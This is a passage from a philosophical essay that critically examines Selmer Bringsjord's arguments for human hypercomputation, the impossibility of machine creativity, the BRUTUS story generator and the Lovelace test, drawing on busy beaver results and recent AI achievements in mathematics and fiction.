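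But a mind can outgrow any fixed k without hypercomputing. A child learns arithmetic, a student learns set theory, and an office computer gets new programs and more memory. If the growth follows a computable rule, a single Turing machine can simulate all of it. If the growth depends on books, teachers and experiments, the person is a machine that receives input, and line 2 doesn't apply to machines that can receive the answer as input.

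The argument therefore depends on line 4. *Hyperminds* states this line about each individual person, but the defense it reports is about humanity: if humanity gets to n, it can get to n+1. These are different claims. No individual lives long enough to compute Σ(n) for every n, and a civilization that keeps adding people, libraries and computers doesn't have a fixed complexity k. Bringsjord and his colleagues deny that line 4 makes people able to solve everything, because some problems are beyond even machines that run for infinitely many steps. They are right about that, but lines 3 and 4 alone still imply that people can compute a function that no Turing machine can, so a computationalist has no reason to accept line 4 without evidence.

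### What the known values show

Hertel tried to support Bringsjord's argument by working out Σ(5), the largest number of 1s that a five-state Turing machine can leave on an initially blank tape and then halt. Such a machine has ten entries in its instruction table, each with 24 options, so there are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, possible machines. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 1s, so Σ(5) is at least 4,098. Known methods had settled all but 1,676,482 machines. Hertel wrote programs that record each machine's tape as a pair of numbers, look for a pattern in how the pair changes, and try to prove by induction that the pattern continues forever. The programs proved that 1,468,620 of the remaining machines never halt. Hertel concluded that Σ(5) was "most likely" 4,098 and called the result a tiny step towards validating Bringsjord's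 argument.

In July 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed Hertel's number when it announced a complete proof that the Marxen–Buntrock machine is the five-state champion. General methods settled almost all the machines, and a few needed individual proofs. The proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a formal proof, verified the full result.

This is poor evidence for line 4. Hertel's programs found the patterns and proved the inductions on ordinary computers, so settling those machines did not require going beyond the Turing limit. Even if people had done all the work by hand, one value would prove little. In *The Zombie Misconception of Theoretical Computer Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be uncomputable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right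 answer. Likewise, a program that prints "4098" computes Σ(5).

Kellett worked with a variant of the Turing machine that can either write or move at each step, but not both. His programs left 98 five-state machines undecided, and he judged from diagrams of their behavior that none of them ever halts. A person may see at once from such a diagram that the machine sweeps back and forth forever, yet need hours to write down a proof. Kellett took this as a sign that human vision works beyond the Turing limit. But one would expect the same gap in any pattern recognizer that can't report how it works, including an artificial neural network. In Radó's original version of the problem, every five-state machine turned out to have a symbolic proof that a computer could check.

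Six-state machines are much harder to analyze. By 2025 one was known to run for more steps than a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below, before halting. Another, called Antihydra, repeatedly multiplies a number by 3/2, rounding down, and halts if the odd results ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. That almost certainly never happens, but in 2025 nobody could prove it, and mathematicians had been stuck on similar problems for decades.

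At larger n there is a barrier in principle. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson described a machine with nearly 8,000 states whose behavior the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, and others later got the number below 750. Such a machine can search for a contradiction in the axioms and halt if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove this. They also cannot prove the maximum number of steps that a halting machine of that size takes, because running the machine past that maximum would then prove that it never halts. The same is true of the value of Σ at a somewhat larger n, because Σ bounds these running times.

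People could adopt stronger axioms, but to determine every value of Σ they would have to keep doing so without ever adopting a false one. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks how much extra information a program would need to compute the next busy beaver value from the present one. It would need some infinitely often, or the whole function would be computable. Line 4 therefore assumes that people will always get the missing information. Gödel, who thought well of human reason, claimed only that either the mind cannot be mechanized or some mathematical questions are absolutely undecidable. Koellner proves this disjunction in his formal system, and also proves that the system can neither prove nor refute either half.

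The size of the numbers involved also weakens Bringsjord's argument. The theorem behind line 2 guarantees that a machine will fail only when n is larger than roughly the machine's own number of states. A Turing machine that imitated a human brain would presumably need billions of states. Computationalism is therefore compatible with people finding Σ(6), Σ(7) and many more values, yet mathematicians already struggle with Σ(6).

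### Reasoning about the infinite

*Superminds* also argues from infinitary logic, which allows infinitely long formulas. The system it uses, called L(ω₁,ω), permits "and" and "or" to join a countable infinity of statements. One can then say that the world contains finitely many things: there is at most one thing, or there are at most two, or at most three, and so on forever. No single sentence of ordinary first-order logic says this. As *Hyperminds* presents it, the argument is:

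1. If all reasoning is computable, every piece of reasoning is equivalent to some deduction in first-order logic.
2. Reasoning with L(ω₁,ω) is not equivalent to any deduction in first-order logic.
3. So not all reasoning is computable.

One objection is that nobody has ever written an infinitely long formula. Logicians write a short expression such as ⋁ₙ φₙ and reason about that. Bringsjord and Zenzen reply that Gödel showed mathematics cannot be reduced to finite symbol manipulation, and that proofs of some truths about the natural numbers need infinitary reasoning.

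This argument conflates computing an infinite object with proving something about it. Computing an infinite object means producing all of it, or answering every question of some kind about it. Proving something about it means writing down finitely many symbols that follow from accepted axioms. Gödel showed that no consistent list of axioms that a program could generate is enough to prove every arithmetical truth, but he did not show that anyone has ever given an infinite proof. Logicians prove their theorems about L(ω₁,ω) in set theory, whose usual axioms are written in first-order logic. Premise 2 is true of deductions that try to translate the infinite formulas one by one, but false of deductions *about* those formulas, which are what logicians produce.

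Bringsjord's 2009 claim that mathematicians reason over uncomputable functions is certainly true, but it has the same weakness. The proof that no program solves the halting problem is about an uncomputable function, yet it takes only a few lines, and the library of Lean, another proof assistant, contains a computer-checked version.

The Riemann hypothesis is a more demanding test. It says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. There are infinitely many of them, so a computer that checked them one at a time would never finish. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).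 The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed it.

Claude and Lean both run on ordinary computers, so machines below the Turing limit found much of a proof about infinitely many objects and checked all of it. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This guidance need not have supplied anything beyond computation, as a defender of *Superminds* could suggest it did, because the proof is a finite text. A program that generated every possible text in order of length and checked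 each one with Lean would eventually have found it, though not in the lifetime of the universe. The same is true of every theorem that has a formal proof. The result also settles a halting question, because Yedidia and Aaronson had built a Turing machine with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Success in proving things about the infinite is therefore no evidence that human minds are more than Turing machines, although none of this proves that they are Turing machines.

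### From hypercomputation to the soul

Bringsjord takes one more step, to substance dualism, the view that a person is something distinct from any physical body. *Superminds* already has a section called "Perhaps Superminds are Simple Souls". The argument is short:

1. Persons hypercompute.
2. Brains do not hypercompute.
3. Therefore, persons are not brains.

The argument is valid, because persons and brains cannot be the same thing if they differ in any property. The support for premise 2 is that neural networks, as scientists usually model them, compute only what Turing machines can. A physicalist, who holds that persons are physical things, can accept premise 2 and give an equally valid argument in reverse: persons are brains, brains do not hypercompute, and therefore persons do not hypercompute.

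Kellett rejects premise 2 instead. He holds that people hypercompute and that the mind is subject to physical law, so he concludes that hypercomputation must occur in nature. His example is a soap film stretched between pins, which seems to find the shortest network that connects them. This problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. But an ordinary computer can solve any case, however slowly, by trying all the possibilities, so a soap film that always found the shortest network would be fast but would not hypercompute. In practice, soap films often settle into longer networks.

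Premise 1 is the one to give up. The case for it consists of a modal argument that machines could use equally well, an unproven assumption about all future values of Σ, and proofs that computers can check. Nobody has found a physical process that clearly hypercomputes, which favors premise 2. There is also plenty of evidence that thinking depends on the brain, since injuries, drugs and anesthetics change or stop it.

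## Creativity and general intelligence in machines

Bringsjord has also spent years building a machine that would appear creative, while denying that it could ever be creative. BRUTUS, the story generator he developed with Ferrucci, specializes in stories about betrayal. In its best-known story, a doctoral student called Dave Striver loves his university and needs three signatures to pass his thesis defense. Professor Hart reads the thesis, calls it first-rate and promises to sign. At the defense Dave answers every question and the other two examiners sign, but Hart does not. Hart deceives himself about this betrayal, and the story ends with him alone in his office, sad about Dave's failure and trying to think of ways to help him.

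Readers found such stories hard to tell from human work. Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007) reports that one of them fooled a British book agent in an informal newspaper experiment. In *EP 7.3*, the digital media scholar Wardrip-Fruin (2008) describes an online contest that put a BRUTUS story beside four by human authors. Of the 2,000 voters, 25% picked out the computer's story, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

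### How BRUTUS writes a story

Bringsjord and Ferrucci define betrayal by the actions, goals and beliefs of two people. In the version that they wrote as code, X betrays Y if:

- Y has a goal.
- X has an evil goal of their own and a plan for reaching it.
- The plan includes thwarting Y's goal.
- The plan also includes telling Y, falsely, that X supports the goal.
- Y believes the lie.

Dave's goal is to graduate, and Hart's lie is his promise to sign. BRUTUS combines this knowledge of a theme with three other kinds. As de Sousa explains in his review of *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, these are knowledge of the story's world (people, events, theses), of language, and of literary technique. The program then works in four steps:

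1. **Theme.** It searches its database for characters and events that fit the pattern of betrayal, and finds Hart, Dave, the lie and the refusal.
2. **Plot.** Each character tries to carry out the plan attached to their goal. One rule makes committee members sign a thesis when the chairman asks them to. Hart's plan, however, consists of lying to Dave and refusing to sign, and it succeeds if the defense ends in failure.
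3. **Structure.** A "story grammar" puts the material in order: the setting, the characters' goals and plans, the evil action, and finally the victim's state.
4. **Language.** Further grammars turn each item into sentences. Some add literary effects. One of them fills a simile with words from a list of bizarre modifiers, which produces "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns."

Wardrip-Fruin went through the code that Bringsjord and Ferrucci published and concluded that the project has "the rough shape of a literary hoax", though he suspects that its makers fooled themselves too. A programmer has to write every character in the database, along with the character's plans and the events they take part in. The program only matches the theme against these ready-made parts, so a program that picked a character at random could have told the same story. The working version of BRUTUS uses a simpler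 list in place of the definition above, with slots for a betrayer, a victim, a lie, an evil action and so on, and it doesn't require the victim to believe the lie.

Bringsjord concedes in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* that BRUTUS doesn't originate stories and that the bleeding suns are Ferrucci's work. So everyone agrees that BRUTUS is not creative. But that tells us little about machines that learn to write from examples, and Bringsjord and Ferrucci need an argument that also covers those.

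### Do algorithms produce anything new?

De Sousa finds the following argument in the book:

1. Only something that merely implements algorithms is a genuine machine.
2. Nothing is creative if it produces nothing new.
3. Algorithms produce nothing new.
4. So nothing that merely implements algorithms is creative.
5. So no machine is creative.

The third line resembles the old idea that the premises of a valid deduction already contain its conclusion. De Sousa replies that people who know mathematics plainly know things that other people don't. He also disputes Bringsjord and Ferrucci's use of non-Euclidean geometry as an example of something completely new. The Jesuit mathematician Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri had worked out many of its consequences in the 18th century, while trying to show that denying Euclid's parallel postulate leads to absurdity. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky mainly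 had to recognize that these strange consequences contained no contradiction.

The argument uses "new" in two senses. In the first, a result is new only if nothing earlier determined it. A deterministic program then produces nothing new, but neither does a person whose brain obeys deterministic laws. In the second, a result is new if nobody had it before. The third line is then false, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 was new in that sense.

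BRUTUS contains no neural networks, and Bringsjord and Ferrucci defend this choice. They say that a robot detective made of neural networks might match Sherlock Holmes, but nobody could learn from it how detectives reason. De Sousa compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. They also point out that neural networks can do nothing that Turing machines can't, so in principle leaving them out costs nothing. De Sousa uses the same fact for an argument in the other direction:

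1. Humans are creative.
2. Human brains are neural networks.
3. So neural networks can be creative.
4. Neural networks are logically equivalent to Turing machines.
5. So Turing machines can be creative.

Bringsjord could reply that the second line is irrelevant, since he doesn't think that a person is a brain. He could also say that two systems can compute the same functions while only one is conscious, and that creativity requires consciousness. De Sousa offers the argument to show that the book assumes its answer and gives readers who think that brains do the creating no reason to change their minds. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can be creative.

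### Fiction and inner experience

The second argument is that good fiction requires an inner life. In *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), Bringsjord proposes a contest between a computer and a master storyteller. Both write a story of less than 500 words from the same opening sentence, for example one about a man called Gregor who wakes up with a tentacle in place of his right arm. The computer wins if a judge can't tell which story it wrote. By then Bringsjord had spent seven years and about $750,000 on artificial authors, but BRUTUS couldn't compete because it had information about universities and none about insects.

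He predicted that no computer would ever beat human storytellers even at this length. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. To write sophisticated fiction, an author must know what it is like to be the characters.
2. Nobody can formalize what an experience is like.
3. A computer can use only what somebody can formalize.
4. So computers cannot write sophisticated fiction.

The second premise comes from the argument about Alvin and his long-lost friend. Even if Alvin does learn something, the first premise is doubtful, because it describes how human authors work, and a reader has only the words on the page. Millions of authors have written about what jealousy or grief is like, and a program might learn to produce similar words without feeling anything. Bringsjord himself expected to build systems that would create "richly drawn characters" without consciousness, so he needs a reason why they would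 always fall short of the best human work.

In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran an experiment similar to Bringsjord's contest. Writers with graduate training in fiction and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both quality and style.

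Imitating a known author is easier than inventing a style, and a short passage is easier to write than a novel. The human competitors were also not writers of the stature of John Updike, whom Bringsjord names as the kind of writer no machine would challenge. Still, if fiction written without experience were bound to be worse, experts should have noticed. The extra training also should not have reversed their preference, since it gave the model more text but no inner life.

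### Interesting stories and Church's thesis

Bringsjord and Ferrucci's third argument concerns readers. People can quickly tell whether a story is interesting, and the book argues that they don't do this by any computable procedure. *Superminds* also attacks Church's thesis, the claim that every function a person can compute mechanically is Turing-computable. The attack depends on a technical notion. A set is "productive" if there is a computable method that takes any program listing only members of the set and finds a member that the program misses. The truths of arithmetic are the classic example, because Gödel's method finds a missing truth for every such program. No program can list all of a productive set, so no program can decide what belongs to it either. The argument then goes:

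1. The set of interesting stories is productive.
2. People can effectively decide which stories are interesting.
3. If Church's thesis is true, a Turing machine can decide whatever people can effectively decide.
4. No Turing machine can decide a productive set.
5. So Church's thesis is false.

The fourth line is a theorem, but the first two lines are hard to defend. Nobody has defined "interesting" precisely enough to prove that the set is productive, and readers disagree about which stories belong to it. People can also read only so much. If Anna can read only stories of up to ten million characters, she has finitely many stories to judge, and a program could in principle look up all her verdicts in a table. The argument therefore needs idealized readers who can judge stories of any length, and nobody has tested such readers.

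The claim that algorithms produce nothing new is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, which describes the set of interesting stories as "productive". By definition, this means that a computer could take any program that lists only interesting stories and produce an interesting story that the program would never list.

Even if both premises are true, the argument may not refute Church's thesis. The thesis covers only mechanical procedures, and judging a story is very different from following such a procedure. If people could decide an uncomputable set by insight, computationalism would be false, but Church's thesis could still be true.

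De Sousa replies that people learn to recognize good stories through long experience, without becoming aware of how they do it. Neural networks also learn to recognize patterns by methods that nobody fully understands. That readers can't state a procedure is therefore poor evidence that they don't use one. De Sousa thinks the best hope for creative machines is a system that generates many variations and keeps the good ones, as evolution does, and a network that had learned to recognize good work could do the selecting.

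### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turn her remark into an alternative to the Turing test, which they think rewards programmers for tricking judges. In the more careful version that Bringsjord gives, a machine A with designer H passes if and only if:

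1. A produces some output.
2. The output is not a fluke hardware error, and A can repeat the processes that led to it.
3. Neither H nor anyone equally well informed and equipped can explain the output in terms of A's design, its stored knowledge and its main functions.

The designer may freeze the machine, inspect it and spend months, or even a year or two, on the explanation. Bringsjord imagines that OTTER, a theorem-proving program, settles a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades. Newspapers would call the program brilliant, but it would fail the test because its designer could explain the proof by pointing to the axioms in the knowledge base, the search algorithm and the rules of inference.

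Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the machine learns, its designer could work out what data led to the result. Riedl's replacement drops the third condition, that the designer be unable to explain the output. A human evaluator asks for, say, a story in which aliens abduct a boy and his girlfriend saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if its story meets all the constraints, and the evaluator can keep adding more. The story need not be better than an average person's. Riedl wrote that no story generator of 2014 could pass, but such requests are routine for the language models of 2026.

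Whether those models pass the original test depends on what counts as an explanation. Their makers know the architecture and the training method, and they can repeat every multiplication that led to a given word. If an account at that level is enough for OTTER, it is enough for a language model, and the model fails. But the makers often can't explain in terms a person could follow why a model produced one plot twist rather than another. If the test requires that kind of explanation, language models pass easily, with their silly mistakes as well as their best stories, because the mistakes are just as hard to explain.

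The third condition of Bringsjord's test measures how well people understand a machine, not how creative it is. If researchers worked out how a model writes its stories, the model would stop passing the test, although neither it nor the stories had changed. Nobody would call Marcel Proust less creative if a neuroscientist explained how his brain produced his novels. De Sousa suspects that creativity may amount to "the right kind of ignorance" in the face of complexity. On his view, BRUTUS seems uncreative because its authors explained it so well, and a far larger system might seem creative only because nobody could follow what it was doing. Bringsjord's test comes close to defining creativity in terms of this ignorance.

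### What Bringsjord says about language models

Bringsjord has long insisted that a creative machine would leave its designer "completely mystified", as he told PRI (2013). In the same report, Stephen Thaler says that his neural network, the Creativity Machine, has done this. Bringsjord explains why he disagrees in Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, an interview posted in December 2022 but apparently recorded about a year earlier, when GPT-3 was the leading language model. There he adds to the Lovelace test the requirement that the output be a remarkable work that nothing earlier anticipated. He says that learned "black boxes" don't count, because engineers set up the learning and knew what old data went into it. By that standard, a novelist's teachers could claim to have explained her novel because they chose the books she read.

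He also argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, isn't creative, because a perfect strategy for Go exists as an algorithm. AlphaGo didn't use that algorithm, which would take far too long to run. By his standard, mathematicians wouldn't be creative either, since exhaustive search would eventually find every formal proof. Yet Bringsjord names the frontiers of mathematics, along with full-length novels, as the places where machines will never match human creativity.

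In the interview, Bringsjord makes several predictions that are easy to check. He says that a machine could "absolutely not" turn one new sentence into a coherent and fairly gripping 500-word story, except by plagiarism. The leading models of 2026 write short stories from sentences that nobody has used before, so they can't simply be copying. He also gives machines "no chance" of working out how many more apples two people with three and five apples need to reach the seventh prime number, and explaining why. The seventh prime is 17, so the answer is nine, and any of the same models will give it with an explanation. Bringsjord also challenged his opponents to produce AI that makes meaningful contributions to mathematics, which he said had never happened, but AI has since made such contributions.

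### Descartes's prophecy

Bringsjord's broadest claim about what machines can do, made in 2009, is that Descartes's old prediction is empirical evidence that people hypercompute. Descartes's two tests for machines were free use of language and reason, "a universal instrument which can serve for all contingencies". He thought a machine would need special parts for every kind of action. Bringsjord's argument requires that no machine has overcome these limits and that hypercomputation is the explanation.

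The second claim was weak even in 2009. Machines of the time failed at many things that later machines did without crossing the Turing limit, so a failure could mean that nobody had found the right program yet. Turing had also removed Descartes's reason for the prediction, because a universal Turing machine needs only a new program, not new parts, to do a new task.

By 2026 the first claim had mostly failed too. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests in 2025 in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Bringsjord would call five minutes too short, since he says in the Mind Matters interview that a chatbot might fool even Einstein for half a minute and that a meaningful test has to last a long time. But Descartes's claim was about using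 language as people do, and anyone can now spend a day discussing novels, contracts and computer programs with a single model. Such a model also comes close to a universal instrument, at least for work that people do with words and symbols.

Machines are still much worse at physical work than at language. General-purpose models can control robots, but less reliably, so part of Descartes's prediction still holds if "all contingencies" includes those in kitchens and on building sites. This doesn't support the argument for hypercomputation, because squirrels also move through cluttered spaces better than most robots, and few people would conclude that squirrels compute uncomputable functions.

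Bringsjord could draw on Searle to argue that language models don't understand what they write, as he says in the interview. But that claim is about strong AI and doesn't bear on Descartes's tests, which were tests of behavior.

He also suggests that understanding language in context may be provably uncomputable. "The camera ate the mouse" sounds absurd until one learns that a cameraman has just filmed a mouse running past, and a sentence could have any context. One can easily invent contexts that make the problem uncomputable. For example, Anna could announce that "the mouse" will refer to her pet if a certain program halts, and to her computer mouse if it doesn't. Working out what she means in every such case would require solving the halting problem. Her friends couldn't do that either, so the example doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines.

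Bringsjord's case against superhuman AI has a similar gap. The statistician I. J. Good argued that once machines match human intelligence, they could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Bringsjord calls this mathematically impossible, because a machine at one level of the hierarchy of computing power cannot create a machine at a higher level. He is right that an ordinary computer can't write a program that solves the halting problem. But a beginner's chess program and the world champion program are on the same level of that hierarchy, and so are BRUTUS and the language models of 2026. Machines could become far better than people at science without moving to a higher level. Bringsjord replies that only speed would then be left to improve, and that nobody ranks Aristotle by how fast he worked. However, a program can also improve by using a better method, which is how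 one chess program can beat another on the same hardware.

### Rapaport's reply

In his 2022 draft for his debate with Bringsjord, Rapaport argues that AI would fail completely only if every aspect of cognition were uncomputable, and programs already handle many aspects. It would fail in part if a single essential aspect were uncomputable. To prove that, someone would have to define the aspect exactly and derive a contradiction from the assumption that a program computes it, as Turing did for the halting problem. Rapaport considers three candidates: consciousness in general, the felt qualities of experience, and mathematical thinking. He finds no generally accepted proof that any of them is uncomputable.

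Felt qualities are the hardest case for Rapaport. He imagines a friendly computer with a pressure sensor that becomes curt after a user hits it and complains the next day that the blow hurt. Engineers could build this with existing technology, but Rapaport leaves open whether the computer would feel anything. He admits that even if such feelings are computable, nobody may ever be able to tell.

The lack of a proof against AI doesn't show that all thinking is computable. Rapaport says that "cognition" is too vague a notion for a mathematical proof, which would rule out a proof for his view as well as one against it. He therefore wants researchers to take language, vision, reasoning and other abilities one at a time and see whether a program can do them. In the interview, Bringsjord says that after so many failures in this kind of research, people should conclude by induction that there is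 a fundamental problem. Rapaport answers that failing to find a program never proves that none exists. His answer was already correct in 2022, and programs have since done several of the things that Bringsjord counted among the failures.
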